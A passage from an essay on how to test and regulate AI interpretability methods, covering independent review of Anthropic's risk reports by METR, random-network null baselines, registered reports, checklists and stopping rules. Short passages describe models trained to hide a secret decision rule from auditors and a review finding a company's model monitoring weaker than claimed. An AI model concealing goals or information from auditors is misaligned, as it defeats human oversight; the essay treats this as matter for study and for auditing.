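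DeepMind's post is a favourable case because it was a concession by people who had worked on the method, and concessions had the largest effect in Eriksson and Simpson's first two studies. It is therefore weak evidence of how readers would treat an unknown critic. Biologists who are starting to use sparse autoencoders may also be as unlikely to read an alignment forum as heart researchers are to read the NeurIPS proceedings.

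### Outside review of unpublished evidence

AI companies keep much of their safety evidence private. If a company claimed that an interpretability method had shown its model to be safe, outsiders could not refute the claim without seeing the model or the results. One solution is to let an independent group examine the evidence and publish its conclusions.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claims for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with access to the internal report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the company's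 report "far from adequate" for ruling out such goals with confidence. Examples that appeared only in the internal report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review is only an example of how outsiders could check claims about attribution methods or sparse autoencoders, because it tested neither. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have removed any passage or blocked publication, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes that did not alter the conclusions.

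A larger review two weeks later had more access and more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they cannot check METR's interpretation of it.

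METR has published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from the automation of research. METR released both the original and an updated version of the review, with an appendix on the differences, much as *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* recommends for scientific papers. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

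In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to hold Anthropic to account, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that such ties would probably disqualify METR under the standards for financial auditors. The objection does not show that any of METR's conclusions were wrong, but a company that chooses its reviewer and controls what is published could advertise a favourable review and hide the reasons for doubt.

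Reviews like these need skilled reviewers whom the company trusts with its secrets. The reviews would be more useful for interpretability if the reviewers could run their own tests. For example, they could repeat an analysis on a network with random weights and publish the scores, even if the company kept the model and its features confidential.

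## Which tests could be required before a method spreads?

Medicare limited the harm from a new brain stent by paying for it only within a trial. No such condition applies to interpretability methods. A researcher can post a paper and release the code on the same day, and people in other fields may use the method before anyone has tested it. Conferences, funders and the developers of software packages could require tests before a method spreads. For example, a randomisation test could have exposed the main fault of guided backpropagation in 2014.

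### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which was on the ICML 2026 programme, proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and report it with the usual safeguards. The title refers to a dead salmon whose brain scan seemed to show activity.

On this view, an explanation is a simpler model that answers questions about a network. Researchers choose which questions it must answer, what kinds of explanation they will accept and how to measure error. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error:

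L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the measure of error. For a linear probe, the question is which label belongs to an activation, the acceptable explanations are linear classifiers, and the error is the share of wrong labels.

Researchers usually make these choices without stating them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that they state them, and report how much error remains and how far the explanation varies with the data and the random seed. They should also compare the explanation with null baselines, check whether other explanations fit equally well, and claim only what they measured. For example, a probe can detect a concept that the network never uses, so its accuracy does not show that the network relies on that concept.

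### The test against random networks

Suppose a linear probe on a trained network detects positive film reviews with an accuracy of 0.81. We train the same kind of probe on 20 copies of the network with random weights, and they score between 0.60 and 0.70. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (number of random networks + 1)

p = (1 + 0) / (20 + 1) = 1/21 ≈ 0.048

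If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of 21 interchangeable networks, with a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. If one random network had scored 0.82, the p-value would have been 2/21, or about 0.095.

If a probe scores 0.81 on a trained network and averages 0.65 on networks with random weights, training accounts for only 0.16 of its 0.31 gain over guessing, which would score 0.50. The other 0.15 comes from information in the words themselves, some of which survives a pass through random layers.

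Twenty random networks are enough for one test at the usual 5% level, but not for many tests. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the standard correction needs a p-value no higher than 0.05/12, or about 0.004, in at least one layer, which takes at least 239 random networks. The computation required is still modest, because nobody has to retrain the original model.

The paper's experiments show how much the comparison can change a conclusion. Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the model. Among probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already present in the representations of single words.

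A claim that language models represent geography survived a comparison with random layers. A probe predicted latitude and longitude from the representations of place names in a small model, Pythia-160m. Its R² was about 0.45, where 1 is perfect, before the text had passed through any layers, and about 0.38 after random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something.

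### Choosing a null baseline

A rule that a method must "beat a null baseline" would be easy to satisfy if the baseline were badly chosen. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts in networks trained to solve differential equations. The researchers considered shuffling each concept's values across the points of a grid, but every concept passed that test easily because the concepts were all smooth and shuffling destroys smoothness. They instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as the baseline, and required a score above the 95th percentile of those networks' scores.

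Different baselines rule out different explanations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether a direction in a model's activity carries a particular cue by comparing it with two kinds of null direction. One comes from the same fitting procedure with shuffled labels, and shows whether the procedure alone can produce the effect. The other is a random direction that resembles the model's usual activity, and shows whether any typical direction would produce it too.

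For attribution methods on text, *ICE* (2026) keeps the words with the highest scores, say the top 20%, and measures how much of the model's prediction survives:

(score with the selected words − score with no words) / (score with the full text − score with no words)

It then does the same for 50 random sets of words. If the method's selection beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%, which ICE counts as strong evidence of faithfulness. However, p would be (1 + 4)/51, or about 0.098, by the formula for random networks, so a single text proves little and researchers need to test many.

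A procedure that always picked emotional words would probably beat random words on film reviews without using the model. Comparison with random networks does not have this weakness, so a requirement for attribution methods should include both comparisons.

### When several explanations fit

An explanation that beats a random network may still be one of several that fit. Suppose a network copies its input x, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit, meaning the part of the network that produces the output, by switching off everything else and checking whether the output stays the same. Either unit alone reproduces every output, so two researchers could publish contradictory circuits, one with only A and the other with only B, that both pass the test perfectly.

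Researchers could test the candidate circuits by forcing A to 1 when x is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0, so it is ruled out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A, so only the circuit with both units remains. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Until someone finds them, the paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits.

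### Replies to five other views

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers five positions that differ from its own.

| View | Reply |
|---|---|
| Better methods will fix the failures, without a statistical framework | Many fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case |
| A network runs one true algorithm, and the aim is to find it | The evidence must first single that algorithm out |
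| If several explanations fit, prefer the simplest | This can end in a tie, as with A alone and B alone |
| Explanations are descriptive statistics and need no causal theory | Many claims are about what would happen if someone changed a component |
| An explanation is good if it is useful | A test of usefulness can also mislead if it has no null baseline or estimate of uncertainty |

The reply about usefulness is good. For example, Colin and colleagues' evidence that saliency maps help people depended on a control group that saw heat maps made without the classifier.

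The paper's framework is not meant for exploratory work, studies of what people understand, or systems that researchers cannot describe as a causal model with a fixed range of inputs. Researchers using it could still choose questions that favour their explanation, though readers would be able to see the choice. The paper also acknowledges that beating a random network is a low bar.

A conference could ask for null baselines and uncertainty estimates now, since reviewers can easily check whether a paper includes them. It could not yet require proof that an explanation is unique, because for most tasks nobody knows how to prove this.

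### Registered reports

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes preregistration as publishing the hypotheses, design and planned analysis before running an experiment, and later reporting any departures from the plan. In a registered report, a journal also peer-reviews the plan and accepts or rejects it before anyone knows the results, so a negative result cannot prevent publication.

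Registered reports contain far more negative results than ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports, mostly in psychology and health, with two ordinary papers and calculated the share of each paper's hypotheses that the results fully supported. *Preregistration in practice* describes two more comparisons, which also included preregistered studies without early review.

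| Comparison | Registered or preregistered: positive results | Ordinary papers: positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony | 35% | 62% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |

The size of the gap depends on what the researchers counted, but all four comparisons found it in the same direction. None was an experiment. People may choose a registered report when they doubt their hypothesis, because it guarantees publication whatever the result, and that alone would produce more negative results. O'Mahony therefore leaves open how much of the gap the format causes.

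Machine learning researchers have tried the format on a small scale. After a trial in computer vision in 2019, a NeurIPS workshop in 2020 reviewed papers that described experiments without any results. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues published 23 papers from the workshop in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, and none has a title about explaining models. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues announced a repeat in 2021 in *The pre-registration workshop*, arguing that machine learning typically rewards only positive results, so groups waste time repeating each other's unpublished failures. The format has not become a condition of publication, and AI research venues do not even require preregistration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

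For an attribution method, the plan could specify the networks and images, the randomisation test, the measure of similarity and the result that would count as failure. Whether integrated gradients passes the test depends on how the maps treat positive and negative signs, so its inventors would have had to choose one treatment before seeing the maps.

The main obstacle to registered reports is finding reviewers. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that registered reports need teams of qualified reviewers, whereas preregistration needs only a third party to timestamp a document. Conferences that already struggle to review finished papers could more easily adopt the minimum that *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends in its own field, which is that authors state whether they preregistered and, if not, explain why. But preregistration alone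 does not stop a team from leaving a bad result unpublished.

### Reporting checklists

A checklist requires researchers to disclose certain facts without requiring a particular result. Sarpong and Commey proposed one in 2026 for studies that use attribution methods. Its ten items cover:

- the model and the output that the scores explain
- what counts as a feature, and how the display treats signs and scale
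- the baseline
- how the method represents a missing feature
- the path or sampling scheme
- the mathematical properties that the method has and lacks
- the number of samples and the random variation
- the result of at least one randomisation test
- one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- known weaknesses that apply to the study

Each answer can be short. In one example, a lender using SHAP to explain a credit model writes under "Known weaknesses" that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the SHAP scores may understate their joint effect.

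The item on randomisation tests would speed up correction the most. A heart researcher who had chosen guided backpropagation from a software menu would have to run a test or look one up, and in doing so would probably discover the critique before publication.

People can also fill in a checklist carelessly. Sarpong and Commey themselves list integrated gradients and gradient times input as passing in their table of published randomisation results, although the 2018 results for both were mixed. The checklist item should therefore require the similarity measure and the treatment of signs, as well as whether the method passed. The same table has no randomisation results for SHAP or LIME, so their users would have to run the test themselves.

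The checklist is a proposal, and no journal is known to require it. It also doesn't restrict which methods researchers can use. They could report that a method had failed every test and still publish its maps, but a reviewer would then have grounds to object.

### Planted ground truth

Researchers can also build a network whose workings they know and check whether a method finds them. InterpBench is a collection of such networks. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), InterpBench's makers wrote short programs for tasks such as counting or sorting and compiled each one into a transformer in which every component has a known role. A compiled network's weights look unlike a trained network's, so they trained a second network to follow the same steps, with a penalty whenever a component not assigned to those steps contributed.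 The paper uses 84 of these networks, with 163 labelled components, to test whether AI agents can work out what each component does.

A simpler test for attribution methods is to plant a cue. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text classifiers in which researchers add a telltale word to the training texts, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the method ranks that word near the top. The second step is essential because a low ranking would be correct if the model ignored the word.

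Circuits found in ordinary language models are a less reliable standard, since the original analysis may have missed something. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses four of them alongside networks from InterpBench. It tests how well the reference circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, instead of assuming that they do this better than the circuits a method returns.

A method that succeeds on planted examples may not do as well on real models. TopK sparse autoencoders recovered far more of the true directions in artificial data than other types did, but had no such advantage on real language models. Tests with planted ground truth are therefore better for rejecting a method than for approving one. If a method cannot find a single telltale word in a small classifier, there is little reason to trust it on a brain scan.

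### Simple alternatives on a practical task

A conference could ask anyone who introduces a method to name one practical task and compare the method with the simplest tool already used for it. Several of the most damaging results in this field came from comparisons with something very simple. An average mask of other patients' X-rays located disease better than most saliency maps, and ordinary linear probes outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders were both already popular when these comparisons were made.

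The simplest alternative to looking inside a language model is often to ask it questions. *Pando* (2026) notes that in earlier tests, where an auditor had to uncover information a model was hiding, questioning could work so well that it was hard to tell whether interpretability tools added anything. *Pando* therefore trains models to follow a secret decision rule, limits how many questions the auditor may ask, and controls whether the model explains itself. The auditor must then predict the model's behaviour. This shows when looking inside the model is worth the effort.

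The inventors of a method have little incentive to strengthen the simple tool they compare it with. An apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders in probing shrank by more than half once ordinary probes could also use the whole text. Someone other than the inventors should choose and tune the simple tool, or at least be free to improve it and publish the new result.

### Stopping rules

A team or funder can also agree in advance which result will end a project. Google DeepMind announced that it was cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders after seeing the results, so the decision depended on the team's willingness to accept disappointing findings. No interpretability team or funder appears to have published a stopping rule.

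The nearest example comes from work on making language models smaller. For *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), researchers published a file setting a pass mark for one main measure before each pilot experiment. They reported a negative outcome.

Fixing a single measure matters. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing on any one measure, and a team may pick the best of five independent measures afterwards, the chance that it passes is

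1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The project also shows how such a rule can fail. The researchers wrote a script to enforce their commitments automatically, but later found no evidence that it had run. Their catalogue of earlier work, which they used to check new proposals, lacked a 2026 paper that had anticipated one of their results.

A funder can enforce a rule more reliably because it controls the next payment. For example, it could pay for one year of work on a new type of sparse autoencoder and make the second year conditional on a test. Probes on the new features would have to beat the best ordinary probe by 0.02 AUC on at least 20 of 100 detection tasks chosen by an outsider. The team would know the target from the start and could dispute it before having anything to lose. Such a rule will sometimes end a project that would have succeeded a few months later, so the funder might allow one extension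 if the team gives its reasons publicly.

### Would requirements stifle exploration?

Researchers often find a new method by playing with a model, and few could state a precise hypothesis at that point. If they needed a registered plan and five tests before they could show anyone a strange heat map, some good ideas would never appear.

Evidence from registered reports is mildly reassuring. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel or creative. But they could not judge any studies that the format had discouraged researchers from doing.

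It would be better to base the requirements on what a researcher claims. A researcher could publish an untested method as a source of hypotheses, but would need to run the tests before claiming that it shows what a model relied on. Software packages could likewise label untested methods as experimental. This would protect uses such as discovering unexpected concepts with sparse autoencoders.

### Would researchers optimise for the test?

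Gupta and Arora showed in 2019 that a small addition lets a failing method pass the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) used the test to compare new saliency methods with older ones, randomising the last three layers of VGG-16. The new methods' maps changed the most, and the paper takes this as a sign of exceptionally strong dependence on what the model has learned. But noisy maps also change a great deal, so a larger change does not show that a method is better. The paper does acknowledge the test's known shortcomings and uses it only alongside other evidence.

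Using the randomisation test only to pass or fail a method would remove the reward for extreme scores. Planted networks offer more protection because a conference could keep some secret and replace them every year. A developer who does not know which word or component matters cannot tune a method to highlight it. Maintaining the collection and running other people's code would take the organisers a lot of work.

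### Could a wrong test kill a good method?

This is the most serious objection, because critics later found flaws in the 2018 tests themselves, and a formal requirement is harder to revise than a paper. The danger also grows with the number of tests. If each of five tests wrongly fails a good method 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a method that must pass all five has a

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

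chance of rejection.

It would be safer to require authors to run the tests and publish the results, but to require a pass only where the test checks what the method is claimed to do. For example, failing a weight randomisation test should count against a method used for debugging, but much less against a map that a doctor uses only to find a shadow on an X-ray.

Organisers should also test a measure before they require it, for example by applying it to a case in which the correct explanation is known. When Chanin tested measures of sparse autoencoders in this way, one measure ranked a perfect autoencoder below several ordinary ones. A conference that required that measure could have rejected the best method.
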